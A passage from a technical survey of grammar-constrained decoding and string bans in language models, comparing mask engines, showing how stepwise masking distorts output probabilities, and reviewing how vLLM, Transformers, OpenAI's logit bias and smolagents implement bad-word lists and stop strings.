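DOMINO can also skip most of the masking by checking the token chosen without a mask and computing the full mask only if that token is illegal. *Structural Automata* proves that when the software always picks the most probable token, masked and unmasked generation agree until the first illegal choice. In that case, DOMINO's shortcut gives the same output as masking at every step.

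*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) presents GreatGramma, a tool that reduces the preparation for large grammars by considering only sequences of terminals that a single token can produce. In the paper's example, terminal B is an "a" followed by one or more "b"s, terminal C is an "a" followed by one or more "c"s, and the grammar requires B and C to alternate, starting with B. At the start, the token "aba" is legal because it completes a B and begins what may become a C. After "ab", it is illegal because it would put one B directly after another. Before generation begins, GreatGramma stores the possible sequences in a table and identifies the tokens that are legal whatever the stack contains, which leaves fewer cases for the parser.

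XGrammar, an engine that the serving programs vLLM and SGLang can use, divides tokens in a similar way. For each grammar state, it stores which tokens are always legal, which are never legal, and which depend on the stack, and it checks only the last group during generation. Another engine, llguidance, computes the whole mask during generation. It arranges the vocabulary in a tree where tokens with the same beginning share a branch, so one illegal byte rules out every token below it. According to Guidance, the project behind llguidance, a fast lexer handles nearly all token checks, and only 0.1% to 1% involve the parser.

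The fastest masks so far come from reading the parser's stack. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove that for any token, a finite automaton can recognize the stacks that permit it. They combine these automata into one that sorts every possible stack into a limited number of classes, each with a precomputed mask. At each step the software runs the current stack through this automaton once and retrieves the mask, so lookup time does not grow with vocabulary size.

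### What current engines cost

The table compares measurements made with Java grammars and Llama 3's vocabulary. For scale, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the XGrammar-2 tests produced 96 tokens per second for a single request, or one about every 10 milliseconds.

| Engine | Preparation | Time per mask | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 2.5 s | 13.7 s | Park and colleagues |
| SynCode | 2,294 s | 49 ms | Park and colleagues |
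| GreatGramma | 167 s | 25 ms | Park and colleagues |
| XGrammar | not reported | 310 ms | Li and colleagues |
| llguidance | not reported | 1.4 ms | Li and colleagues |
| Parser stack classification | 467 s | 0.0024 ms | Li and colleagues |

Both studies timed GreatGramma on Java and got similar results (25 and 21 milliseconds), which makes the rows easier to compare. But each group was comparing its own software with other people's, and an engine's results vary widely with the grammar. The documentation of llguidance 1.7.5 gives about 50 microseconds per token for a vocabulary of 128,000. The stack-classification study measured a similar time for it on JSON schemas (73 microseconds), but 0.8 to 1.8 milliseconds on Java and SQL.

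The results for XGrammar diverge more. In the stack-classification study, it needed about 26 milliseconds per mask even on JSON schemas. The XGrammar-2 study found that it took little time per token on tool calls and that the slow part was preparation, which took more than a second.

Preparation time matters most for agents, because each request may come with a different set of tools and so a different grammar. XGrammar-2 cuts preparation to about 10 milliseconds by reusing parts of earlier grammars and building most masks only when the model reaches the states that need them. On a collection of about 11,000 JSON schemas, the full set of improvements reduced average preparation time from 4,960 to 5.4 milliseconds but raised the time per mask from 46 to 126 microseconds. Generation with XGrammar-2 was at most 6% slower than unconstrained generation. The average start-up time of llguidance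 is 2 milliseconds, according to Guidance.

Stack classification instead takes longer to prepare so that it can compute masks faster. Preparation took 28 seconds for a typical JSON schema, and 78 minutes and 255 gigabytes of memory for SQL. With the smallest Llama 3 model, a user would have to generate JSON for about 25 seconds, or SQL for about 47 minutes, before the faster masks made up for the preparation time. The method suits a fixed grammar that many people share, but not a schema that a developer uses once.

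A grammar can change while the model is writing, for example when new code declares a variable that later lines can use. The simple solution is to process the whole text again under the new grammar. Hua and colleagues instead update only the parts of the analysis that the new rules affect. This made a typical update about 11 times faster and produced the same masks.

A ban on a fixed string has none of this overhead. Its automaton has no stack, its masks are computed before generation starts, and each step takes one lookup.

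### Exact in theory, approximate in some software

The proofs apply to the constructions, but an engine that implements one can depart from it through shortcuts or programming errors. Park and colleagues found that SynCode masked valid tokens in their Go tests, probably because it looks only a fixed number of terminals ahead. XGrammar failed on all three of their programming-language grammars. It could not process the Java grammar, and it crashed or ran forever on the Go and Python grammars. In the later stack-classification study, XGrammar did run on Java and Go, where it accepted at least 99.7% of valid programs.

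That study also tested whether engines accept valid files and reject invalid ones. Most engines handled more than 99% of files correctly, but Formatron handled only 67% correctly on SQL. Some of the remaining errors arose because the lexer that GreatGramma and stack classification both use assumes that a character never spans two tokens.

A lexer can also cause errors by always taking the longest terminal that fits. GreatGramma's lexer does this, so it treats the two closing brackets in the Java type `List<List<T>>` as a single shift operator. Bouayad (2026), in *Weave of Formal Thought*, argues that most engines only approximate the mask for real programming languages because they cannot handle details like this or Python's indentation. His engine tracks several possible readings of an unfinished terminal and allows a token if at least one reading remains possible. He describes it as exact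 for every grammar that meets standard assumptions and is written for Tree-sitter, a parsing tool used in code editors.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that decoding only joins the characters of the tokens in order, but some decoders also change the text. If a decoder deletes the space before a full stop, the model can write "end" followed by " ." and the reader sees "end.", even if the rule forbids that string. Special tokens that produce no text can also cause errors. The automaton must stay in the same state when one appears. If the software resets it instead, the model can write "ca", a special token and then "b", and the reader sees "cab" even if the rule forbids it.

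The software must also apply the mask to every token that ends up in the output. This needs care in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one accepts or replaces them. Koo and colleagues note that the automaton must be able to return to an earlier state when the larger model rejects a draft. The software must also mask the larger model's token choices, since a replacement could otherwise break the rule.

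The guarantee also doesn't cover changes that other programs make to the text afterwards. In a JSON string, the model can write the letter c as the escape code `\u0063`. The raw output `\u0063ab` does not contain "cab", but a program that reads the JSON gets "cab". A chat window that supports Markdown displays `c**ab**` as "cab" with the last two letters in bold. To prevent this, a developer has to write the rule for the text in its final form, or forbid these spellings too.

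Finally, the rule has to express what the developer meant. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), which builds grammars while a model writes code, limits its guarantee to the decoding procedure and does not cover whether the finished program does the right thing. A mistake in the rule can also block good output. While preparing their tests, the developers of stack classification found that the SQL grammar supplied with SynCode had no NOT operator in its logical expressions. An engine that enforced that grammar perfectly would have blocked any query that needed NOT.

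## Formal results: what enforcement does to probabilities

An exact mask determines which texts a model can write, but it also changes how likely the model is to write each permitted text. A small example model makes the arithmetic easy to follow. It uses the toy tokenizer and always writes two tokens. The first is ca or bc, each with probability 0.5. After ca, the model picks b with probability 0.9 or s with probability 0.1, and after bc it always picks s. (A real model would give every other token a small probability too.)

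| Tokens | Text | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| [ca, b] | "cab" | 0.45 |
| [ca, s] | "cas" | 0.05 |
| [bc, s] | "bcs" | 0.50 |

### Adding up the tokenizations

The probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenizations, so a check that scores only the canonical one can understate the chance of a forbidden string but never overstate it. This model writes "cab" 45% of the time, as the tokens [ca, b]. A developer who encodes "cab" and looks up the probability of the result would get 0%, because the encoder returns the single token cab, which the model never picks.

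With real models the error is often small, since the canonical tokenization usually holds almost all the probability. When Geh and colleagues estimated the full sum for strings from a question-answering test, it was never meaningfully higher than the canonical probability. But for "Hypnopaturist", the canonical tokenization holds only 0.04% of the probability and [Hyp, no, patu, rist] holds 99.5%, so a canonical score would be about 2,500 times too low.

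The error can also build up over longer texts. In their paper on character-level models, Vieira and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to score 4,000 bytes of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The canonical tokenization gave 0.66 bits per byte, while summing over the most probable tokenizations gave 0.53. At that rate, the canonical tokenization of a 100-byte passage has about 1/8,000 of the passage's probability. The two results probably differ because WikiText has unusual spacing around punctuation. In their paper on canonical encodings, Vieira and colleagues report that GPT-2 gives the canonical tokenization of one WikiText passage 2.7% of the probability.

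### Why the sum is hard to compute

Counting tokenizations is easy because every way of reaching a given position in the text counts the same, so the software can store just one number per position. That isn't enough for probabilities, because a language model's next-token probabilities depend on all the earlier tokens, so two tokenizations that reach the same position can continue with different probabilities.

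Geh and colleagues prove that computing the sum is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof uses a text that repeats "abc" and ends in a row of d's. The vocabulary allows each "abc" to be split as [a, bc] or [ab, c], which stand for the values "true" and "false" of a logical variable. The model in the proof gives each d a high probability only if the earlier splits make a particular part of a logical formula true. The number of combinations of values that satisfy the whole formula can then be calculated from the text's total probability, and counting these combinations is a standard #P-complete problem. A similar construction shows that finding the single most probable tokenization is NP-complete.

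These worst-case results assume that a model can have any next-token probabilities that it can compute in a reasonable time. They do not show that the sum is hard to estimate for trained models. Geh and colleagues estimate the sum by generating random tokenizations of the text, using a mask that allows only tokens that fit the text, and weighting each sample to correct for the mask. For short strings, the estimate eventually reached the true value.

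### Coverings and next-character probabilities

A developer may also want the probability that the output begins with certain characters. Infinitely many texts begin with "cab", but Vieira and colleagues reduce the calculation to a finite sum over a set they call a covering. The covering of a character prefix contains every token sequence whose decoded text begins with the prefix but would not without the last token. The last token may extend past the prefix.

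In the toy tokenizer, the covering of "cab" has seven members: [cab], [ca, b], [ca, bc], [c, ab], [c, abs], [c, a, b] and [c, a, bc]. Every output that begins with "cab" starts with exactly one of them, so their probabilities add up to the probability of the prefix. They are also seven of the 11 sequences needed for a complete ban on "cab". The other four start with bc, which supplies the c, followed by a member of the covering of "ab". A program can therefore calculate the chance that the model completes a forbidden string next by adding the probabilities of the sequences in the covering of the missing characters.

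Coverings also give the probability of the next character:

p(next character is b, given "ca") = p(covering of "cab") / p(covering of "ca")

For the example model, this is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9.

The number of token sequences in a covering can grow exponentially with the length of the prefix, but a few sequences usually hold nearly all the probability. Of the 36,608 sequences that cover "Hello, worl" under GPT-2's vocabulary, the one that spells "Hello, world" in three tokens holds 98.2%. Vieira and colleagues therefore build the covering one character at a time and keep only the K most probable candidates, treating sequences that differ only in an unfinished last token as one candidate. The running time then grows linearly with the length of the text. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B on a single graphics card.

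| K | Error per byte | Bytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00016 | 36.0 |
| 8 | 0.00004 | 26.7 |
| 32 | 0.00003 | 11.4 |
| 64 | 0.00002 | 5.9 |

The error is the Jensen–Shannon distance between a run's next-byte probabilities and those of a reference run with K = 128, and it is zero when the two are identical. The reference is itself an approximation, so the table shows that the results settle quickly as K grows, but not exactly how far they are from the true probabilities. A model trained on random splits would spread its probability over more tokenizations and would probably need a larger K.

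At K = 8, the method processes about five English words per second, a speed better suited to measuring a model than to serving users. If only the prompt has to be handled as characters, the software can sample a member of the prompt's covering in proportion to its probability and then generate tokens as usual. This gives the exact probabilities for a prompt that ends inside a token, whereas token healing only approximates them.

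### Masking one step at a time

Suppose a developer bans "cab" with an exact mask. The example model still begins with ca half the time, because "ca" is permitted. The mask then removes b, so the model has to pick s. It now writes "cas" 50% of the time, ten times as often as before, and "bcs" the other 50%.

The natural standard is the model's own distribution conditioned on obeying the rule. Conditioning removes "cab" and scales up the probabilities of the remaining texts by the same factor, so "bcs" stays ten times as likely as "cas". The permitted texts have a total probability of 0.55, so "cas" should appear with probability 0.05 / 0.55, or 1 in 11.

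Stepwise masking goes wrong at the first token. It treats ca and bc as equally good because both can lead to a permitted text, although the model would break the rule 90% of the time after ca and never after bc. Alpay and Senturk give the formula for the correct probability of each token. Let h be the probability that the model, continuing without a mask, finishes with an output that obeys the rule. Then:

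p(token, given the text so far and the rule) = p(token, given the text so far) × h(after the token) / h(before the token)

For ca, this gives 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.55 = 1/11. A mask checks only whether h is zero.

The distortion can be much larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a model that writes five random binary digits under the rule that if the first digit is 1, the rest must be 1 too. Of the 17 permitted strings, 16 start with 0 and the other is 11111. Each should have probability 1/17, but under stepwise masking the model starts with 1 half the time and then has to finish with 1s, so it writes 11111 half the time. With 20 digits, the string of ones would still appear half the time, although its correct probability is 1 in 524,289.

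The maximum distortion depends on how often the model would break the rule without a mask. Given the same random draws, masked and unmasked generation are identical until the unmasked model picks a token that the mask forbids, so every permitted text is at least as likely with the mask as without it. The same is true of exact conditioning, so the two methods can differ only in how they redistribute the probability of forbidden outputs. If an unmasked model would write a banned string in one output out of 1,000, the probability of any kind of output differs between the two methods by at most 0.1 percentage points.

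Masking is thus nearly harmless when it forbids strings the model rarely writes. It is riskier when the model strongly favors the forbidden string, or when the rule requires a format the model would seldom produce unprompted. In those cases the mask lets the model begin a text it would normally finish in a forbidden way, then forces a continuation to which the model assigns low probability. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) points out that with some grammars the model may even keep opening brackets and never complete a valid output. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the same analysis to speculative decoding, which does not avoid the problem.

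### Sampling from the exact distribution

The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, in which the software generates complete outputs without a mask and discards those that break the rule. The example model averages 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8, drafts per accepted output. For a ban on a rare string, the average is barely above one, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that there is no general limit on how many drafts the method may need. Parys and colleagues put the acceptance rate below 1% in many structured domains.

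Backtracking resembles rejection sampling but usually gives different probabilities. If the example model writes [ca, b], the software returns to the start, masks ca and samples again. The second attempt is then always "bcs", which makes "cas" too rare.

| Method | "cas" | "bcs" |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise masking | 50% | 50% |
| Backtracking with ca masked | 5% | 95% |
| Rejection sampling (exact) | 9.1% | 90.9% |

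Without the extra mask, backtracking would be exact here, but only because the forbidden string is at the start of the text. In a longer output, the software keeps the text before the string, even if that text made a violation likely, whereas rejection sampling discards it.

Calculating h in advance would remove the need for rejected drafts, but it is generally infeasible. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that finding the total probability of the permitted outputs is #P-hard even for a rule that only fixes the output's length. A finite automaton can easily represent such a rule, so the difficulty comes from the model, whose probabilities depend on the whole text so far.

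Parys and colleagues instead improve rejection sampling with a method called CARS. It generates drafts without a hard mask, records which next tokens would have been invalid at each position, and subtracts their probability from later drafts. In the example, once a draft begins with ca, CARS records that b is invalid there. It lowers its estimate of h after ca from 1 to 0.1, and its estimate for the whole output from 1 to 0.55. The next draft begins with ca with probability 1/11, as the exact distribution requires, and no later draft fails. Parys and colleagues prove that the accepted outputs follow the exact distribution even while the estimates are incomplete.

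CARS still rejects most drafts when the rules are difficult. In one set of tests on fuzzing, in which developers feed a program many varied inputs to expose bugs, it rejected between 70% and 95% of drafts after 100 samples, or roughly 3 to 20 drafts per accepted output. An older method that learns only from the point where a draft failed sometimes still rejected more than 99% after 1,000 samples. CARS works best when someone needs many outputs from the same prompt, because the later ones benefit from the earlier drafts.

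Other methods accept some bias to save computation. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* describes sequential Monte Carlo as a correction for stepwise masking. This method develops several drafts in parallel and tends to replace those that have become improbable with copies of better ones. It approaches the exact distribution as the number of drafts grows, but Parys and colleagues object that such methods offer no principled way to tell when there are enough drafts. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the stepwise mask and trains the model under it, with rewards for complete outputs. This training adapts the model to the mask but does not recover the original distribution.

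### Allowing only canonical output

In June 2025, Chatzi and colleagues and Vieira and colleagues independently proposed another approach, which is to rule out noncanonical tokenizations so that each text has only one tokenization. Chatzi and colleagues prove that with BPE and two other common types of tokenizer, a noncanonical sequence stays noncanonical whatever tokens follow. Software can therefore apply the round-trip test (decode, encode again and compare) while the model is writing, and mask every token that would make the sequence noncanonical.

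Chatzi and colleagues' algorithm avoids testing the whole vocabulary at each step. It adds random noise to the tokens' scores, tests the tokens from the highest score down, and takes the first one that passes. This gives the same probabilities as a full mask. The first or second token normally passes, because most of the probability is usually on canonical tokens.

Vieira and colleagues use the canonicality rate Z, the probability that a model's complete output is canonical, to measure how much enforcing canonical output can improve the model. Exact conditioning on canonical output sets the probability of every noncanonical sequence to zero and divides the probability of every canonical one by Z. Training text is always canonical, so the log-loss on each text (minus the logarithm of its probability) falls by exactly −log Z. They prove that the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the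 true distribution of token sequences, a standard measure of poor fit, falls by the same amount. If half of a model's outputs are canonical, the gain is one bit per text.

Masking one step at a time distorts the relative probabilities of canonical sequences, as it does with a ban. But it cannot worsen the fit to canonical text, because removing noncanonical tokens never lowers the probability of the canonical ones. The table gives the average log-loss (lower is better) in bits per text on two collections.

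| Model and collection | No constraint | Stepwise mask | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Penn Treebank | 201.0 | 200.7 | 199.1 |
| GPT-2 small, WikiText | 369.2 | 367.0 | 367.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Penn Treebank | 161.5 | 161.5 | 160.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WikiText | 248.2 | 245.8 | 246.8 |

The gains are about 1% at most, but the 1.4 bits that Llama 3.1 8B gains from exact conditioning imply a canonicality rate of only about 38% for unprompted output. A single unusual split makes even a long output noncanonical. GPT-2, for instance, sometimes writes " normalized" as " normal" and "ized", although its vocabulary has a token for the whole word. Vieira and colleagues also fine-tuned two GPT-2 models with the mask in place, which improved results by at most 0.3 bits over ordinary fine-tuning.

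A better fit to token sequences does not guarantee better text. Chatzi and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply to the probabilities of texts, because a text may lose the probability of its noncanonical tokenizations and gain less in return. They compared canonical and ordinary generation on German translation, spell checking, rephrasing and mathematics problems, using only cases where the ordinary output was noncanonical. These made up 5% to 29% of ordinary outputs, depending on the model and task. On every task, canonical generation scored the same or up to 0.02 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, and it took about the same time per token. Most of the differences were within the margin of error, so the experiment shows no gain in quality and little harm.

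Requiring canonical output closes only some of the gaps in a token ban that enforces a character rule. It rules out the alternative tokenizations [ca, b], [c, ab] and [c, a, b], so banning the token cab would stop the model from writing "cab" as a text on its own. But [bc, ab] and [bc, abs] are canonical, so the model can still write "bcab" and "bcabs". The requirement shortens the list for a complete ban from 11 sequences to three, these two and [cab], but the developer still has to find every match that spans a token boundary or use an exact character mask.

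Enforcing both canonical output and a required format means checking the two rules together, as with any pair of rules. If the output must begin with "cab", only cab can be the first token, because after c or ca every token that continues the required string makes the sequence noncanonical.

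## Software evidence: how bans and stop strings are implemented

An exact mask for a forbidden string needs one lookup per step, but the ban features in widely used software rarely use such a mask. Most ban token IDs or fixed token sequences. For stop strings, which end generation when they appear, software usually checks the decoded text and misses much less. Source code and bug reports can show that a particular version misses a string, but not how often models write that string in real use.

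### OpenAI's logit bias and AI Dungeon

OpenAI's `logit_bias` setting takes token IDs and a value between −100 and 100 for each. A value of −100 multiplies a token's odds by e^−100, or about 4 × 10^−44, so in practice the model never picks it. The setting works only on supported models in OpenAI's Chat Completions API.

OpenAI's sample code discourages the word "time" by setting a bias of −100 on two tokens, one with a leading space and one without. OpenAI warns that these two tokens do not cover capitalized forms or other ways of splitting the word. If a word takes more than one token, the sample code stops with an error. The bias applies to individual tokens, not sequences, so the developer would have to penalize one of the word's tokens everywhere in the output.

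Latitude's test with the capital of France shows that bias values are hard to choose. GPT-3 gave the token " Paris" a probability of 41%. A bias of −1 lowered this to 20%, still just ahead of " par" at 18%. At −10 the model switched to " paris", and when Latitude lowered " par" as well, it answered "France is a country".

When a player of AI Dungeon banned a word, Latitude's software searched GPT-3's vocabulary, ignoring case, for tokens that spelled exactly that word with or without a leading space. It gave each of these tokens a bias of −100, and if the word could also be split into several tokens, it lowered the score of the first token. OpenAI accepted at most 300 biased tokens per request at the time, so a player could ban no more than 100 words like "suddenly", which has three single-token forms.

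This search found the common forms of a word but not longer tokens that contain it. A model could also still spell " suddenly" with shorter tokens. Latitude gave no figures for how often banned words still appeared in the output.

### Bad-word settings in Transformers and vLLM

The `bad_words_ids` setting in Transformers, Hugging Face's open-source library, takes token sequences rather than words, so the developer has to encode each word first. In an example from Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, GPT-2 describes a cake as "a bit of a mess". With "mess" banned, it writes "a bit of a surprise". The example encodes the word with a leading space, so the ban would not cover "mess" after a hyphen or an opening quotation mark.

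A related setting, `sequence_bias`, raises or lowers the score of a sequence instead of banning it. Hugging Face demonstrates it on a small Qwen model that completes a name as "Donald John Trump". Lowering the score of "Trump" changes nothing, because the model uses the token with a leading space. Lowering the score of " Trump", with the space, produces "Donald John Harper".

Both settings run the same code, which changes the score of only the last token in a sequence, and only when the output so far ends with the sequence's earlier tokens. If the sequence is a single token, the code changes its score at every step. Masking the last token is enough to block the sequence, and it leaves the same tokens available in other words. But the mask acts after the model has written the beginning of the banned word, so the model has to continue it in some other way. Hugging Face therefore suggests also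 lowering the score of the sequence's beginning, or using beam search, which develops several candidate outputs at once.

vLLM, an open-source program for serving models to many users, has a similar setting called `bad_words`. According to a comment in vLLM's *logits process*, an older version of the code, the developers based it on the code in Transformers. The main difference is that the developer enters words and the software encodes them.

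vLLM encodes each word once without a leading space and once with one. It always blocks the sequence without the space. It blocks the other sequence only if it has the same number of tokens and a different first token. The table applies this rule to three words whose GPT-3 tokens Latitude published.

| Word entered | Without a space | With a space | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | one token | one token | both |
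| "paris" | par, is | " par", is | both |
| "suddenly" | several tokens | one token | only the form without a space |

With this vocabulary, a ban on "suddenly" would leave the token " suddenly" available, which is the form the model would normally use mid-sentence. Entering the word with a leading space does not help, because vLLM removes leading spaces before encoding it. The developer would have to look up the token's number and block it with vLLM's `logit_bias` setting.

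The length condition probably exists for tokenizers that turn a space into a separate token. With those tokenizers, the version with a leading space is the same sequence with one more token in front, so blocking the shorter sequence also blocks the longer one. The condition fails when adding the space makes the sequence shorter.

vLLM does not add capitalized forms either. And since it encodes each word outside any sentence, it misses splits that depend on neighbouring punctuation, such as the four-token split of "útvarového" that Jon and colleagues found after a quotation mark.

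### What vLLM's developers knew

The developers discussed some of these gaps in early 2025, when 22quinn (2025) proposed adding `bad_words` to vLLM's new engine with the same logic as in the old one. In 22quinn's test, a small model's self-introduction included the phrase "a student at the University of California, Berkeley". With "at the" banned, the phrase became "a student at a private school in the city". The software masked " the" after " at" but left it available after " in".

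The test shows the mask stopping the listed sequence, so a developer called AlpinDale went too far in seeing no use in banning only the last token. AlpinDale also described the feature as "an incomplete solution to a very real problem". Another developer, njhill, raised the more serious objection that the software does not compare strings, so the banned string could still appear. When 22quinn asked whether different token sequences could produce the same words, njhill confirmed that they could.

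njhill had first suggested leaving `bad_words` out of the new engine until someone wrote a better version. He later approved the code, which he still considered inefficient and flawed, because the developers wanted the feature soon and could improve it afterwards. They merged it on March 8, 2025. vLLM's current documentation still describes a ban on the last token of a sequence.

The discussion also covered two ways to implement a real string ban, both of which would amount to backtracking. AlpinDale argued that the scheduler, which decides what the model computes next, would have to be able to undo tokens and hold back text. njhill thought that code outside the engine could handle most of this by requesting a single token with certain tokens disallowed, then letting the model continue without that restriction.

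### String bans in local software

Some programs for running models on a personal computer can already ban whole strings. Sukino, who publishes a list of clichés to keep out of role-play stories, names KoboldCPP, TabbyAPI and other software based on the exllama library. Such programs generally enforce string bans by backtracking, as does the Antislop sampler of Paech and colleagues.

The software may have to return to the start of the string more than once. Suppose the model writes [bc, ab] in the toy tokenizer, which produces "cab" inside "bcab". The software deletes both tokens and the model's stored calculations for them, masks bc at that position and samples again. If the model now writes b, it can still begin "cab" at the next position with the token cab, ca or c. Each time the model completes the string this way, the software returns to the position after b and masks the token that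 began the match.

After at most four returns, the model can no longer write "cab" there. The ban has no tokenization gap, because the software searches text.

A list written for string bans can damage the output of software that bans only tokens. Sukino's list includes "tapestry of", "the weight of" and "her eyes gleam". A program that splits these phrases into tokens and bans each one would block common words such as " of" and " eyes" throughout the output. Sukino warns that using the list with such software "will break the model".

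A setting that blocks token sequences, such as vLLM's `bad_words`, would avoid this damage but miss many of the phrases. Some entries deliberately end partway through a word, such as "sending shive", which a string search finds in "sending shivers". But an encoder may split "shive" and "shivers" into different tokens, and then banning the tokens of "shive" does not block "shivers". The same thing happens in the toy tokenizer, where "bca" becomes [bc, a] but "bcab" becomes [bc, ab].

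### How software finds stop strings

Stop strings are easier to enforce than bans because the software only has to detect the string and cut the text. After each token, vLLM 0.9.1 looks for a stop string of n characters in the token's decoded text and the n − 1 characters before it, so it finds every match that ends in the new token. If the stop string is "cab" and the model writes [bc, abs], the software cuts "bcabs" back to "b".

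The search covers only the output, so it misses a stop string that begins in the prompt. The code also has two less obvious gaps:

- A developer can set a minimum number of tokens, and the software does not look for stop strings until the output reaches it. Later searches cover only recent text, so a stop string that the model completed too early stays in the output.
- If one token completes two stop strings, the software cuts the text at the one that comes first in the developer's list. Suppose the list is "s", then "cab", and the model writes [c, abs]. The software cuts the text before the s, and the reader sees "cab".

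Both follow from that version's code, and the second should be rare because it happens only when two stop strings end in the same token.

Transformers compares tokens instead of searching text because its developers wanted a check that could be compiled to run on a graphics card or similar chip, where ordinary string functions are not available. Before generation begins, it works out where each token in the vocabulary could fit in the stop string, including tokens that extend past either end. After each new token, it checks backwards from the end of the output. If the stop string is "cab" and the output tokens are [bc, abs], it first matches the start of "abs" to the last two letters of the stop string, then matches the remaining "c" to the end of "bc". Hugging Face gives similar examples for the stop string "stop", such as "las" followed by "topper".

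For the type of model behind most chatbots, Transformers looks for stop strings in a sequence that includes the prompt. A match must include part of the newest token, so a stop string that lies wholly in the prompt does not end generation. The check should still find a stop string that begins in the prompt and ends in the output. vLLM 0.9.1 would miss such a string.

A simpler check caused a bug in smolagents, a library for building agents. Its default stop strings include "Calling tools:", which should end the model's turn. In *BUG*, the user MaxBourdon reported that version 1.21.2 sometimes let the model continue. The software checked whether the decoded text ended with the stop string, but a Qwen coding model had produced a single token containing both the colon and a line break. The text therefore ended with the line break, and the check failed. It kept failing because later tokens added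 more text after the stop string.

In MaxBourdon's example, the agent correctly joined the strings "foo" and "bar" as instructed, but then went on to write "Calling tools:" and an imitation of a tool call. This is stronger evidence than reading the code alone, because the fault appeared in an ordinary run with default settings. MaxBourdon proposed searching a short window of recent text, as vLLM does, and reported that the average step was much faster with this change. A separate function that removes stop strings from the finished text needed a similar correction.

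Eleven token sequences can write "cab" in the toy tokenizer. The table shows how many of them each feature would miss.

| Feature | What the developer enters | Sequences missed (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's `logit_bias` | the token cab, at −100 | 10 |
| vLLM's `bad_words` | "cab" | 10 |
| Transformers' `bad_words_ids` | the sequence [cab] | 10 |
| Transformers' `bad_words_ids` | all 11 sequences | 0 |
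| Stop string in smolagents 1.21.2 | "cab" | 5 |
| Stop string in vLLM 0.9.1 | "cab" | 0 |
| Stop string in Transformers | "cab" | 0 |

The five sequences that smolagents would miss end in the token bc or abs, which extends past the end of "cab". vLLM finds all 11 sequences when "cab" is a stop string but blocks only one when it is a bad word. A developer could therefore ban a string by writing an outer program that sets it as a stop string, lets vLLM cut the output before it, and asks for a different continuation. If the cut falls inside a token, as it does after the b of [bc, ab], the text in the new request ends partway through the token the model would have used, which can distort what the model writes next.

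### Holding back streamed text

Many applications stream their output, showing each piece of text as soon as the model has written it. The software may therefore show the beginning of a stop string before it can recognize the whole string. It can remove that text from the final output, but the reader has already seen it.

The usual solution is a rolling buffer, which holds back the most recent characters. The tutorial *stop string matcher* explains it with the stop string `</answer>`. When the model has written `</an`, the software holds back those characters. If the next token is `swer>`, the stop string is complete and the software shows none of it. If the next token is `gle bracket`, the text can no longer become the stop string, so the software releases it.

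For a stop string of n characters, the buffer never needs more than n − 1 characters, because n matching characters would complete the string. vLLM holds back n − 1 characters, where n is the length of the longest stop string in the list. With `</answer>`, the displayed text stays eight characters behind until generation ends, whether or not the held characters resemble the stop string. vLLM uses no buffer if the developer wants the stop string to appear in the output.

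Software can reduce this delay by holding back only text that matches the beginning of a stop string. *llm-tokenizer 1.4.0*, a Rust library, has a separate status for such text. It also uses an Aho–Corasick automaton, as XGrammar-2 does for tool-call tags.

Backtracking needs a buffer for the same reason. Without one, readers would see part of a banned phrase before it disappeared. If the string is an access key, almost all of it could reach the screen before the software detected it. If another program receives the stream, it may act on text that the model later replaces. An exact mask avoids this problem because the software never has to take back a token, though the mask still allows harmless beginnings of the forbidden string, such as "ca".

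### Stop strings and split characters

In 2026, the stop-string check in Transformers had a gap that affected characters split across several tokens. One test used the tokenizer of Qwen2.5, a family of Chinese models, to run the check on fixed texts that ended in a stop string.

| Text | Stop string | Tokens that contain it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 대화 끝 | 끝 | 3 | missed |
| 작업 완료 | 완료 | 3 | missed |
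| 응답 종료 | 종료 | 2 | found |
| 结束 | 结束 | 1 | found |

The Korean word 끝 ("end") is a single character made of the bytes EB, 81 and 9D. At the start of a text, the tokenizer encodes it as one token. After a space, it uses three tokens, the first of which contains both the space and the byte EB. A developer who stops generation only on the single token for 끝 would therefore miss the word when it is encoded this way after a space.

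The check missed the stop string 끝 for two reasons. It decoded each token in the vocabulary separately, which turned incomplete characters into replacement characters that match nothing. It also looked back only as many tokens as the stop string had characters, so it looked back one token when 끝 took three.

The test used no model, so it doesn't measure how often the fault occurs. But these splits are canonical because the tokenizer produced them. A model trained on Korean text would normally write 끝 after a space this way, so the fault could have affected ordinary output. Both failures were in Korean. The same fault would affect any Chinese or Japanese character that a tokenizer splits, but the Chinese stop string in the test was a single token.

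Newer code in Transformers removes both causes by comparing bytes. It matches 9D with the last byte of 끝, then 81 with the middle byte, and then finds EB at the end of the token that begins with a space. It also measures the stop string in bytes, so it looks back three tokens instead of one. Comparing bytes does not create false matches in valid text, because UTF-8 never uses the same byte value both to start a character and to continue one.

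The fix depends on the software detecting which of two common methods the tokenizer uses to represent bytes. For any other tokenizer, the software still compares characters, so the gap may remain. The correction that MaxBourdon proposed for smolagents has the same weakness, because it decodes each new token separately. vLLM 0.9.1 should avoid the problem, since it searches the joined text and skips the search when a token adds no characters.

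## Experiments on prompts that end inside a token

When a prompt ends partway through a token that the model would normally use, the encoder splits the text in an unusual place, and this distorts what the model writes next. Researchers call this the partial token problem, the prompt boundary problem or tokenization bias.

Vieira and colleagues demonstrate the problem with GPT-2 and the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The model gives the token " one" a probability of 0.98 and completes the proverb with "one-eyed man is king". Adding a space to the end of the prompt cuts the probability of "one" to about 5 in 10 million, and the model writes "ills of the world are seen" instead.

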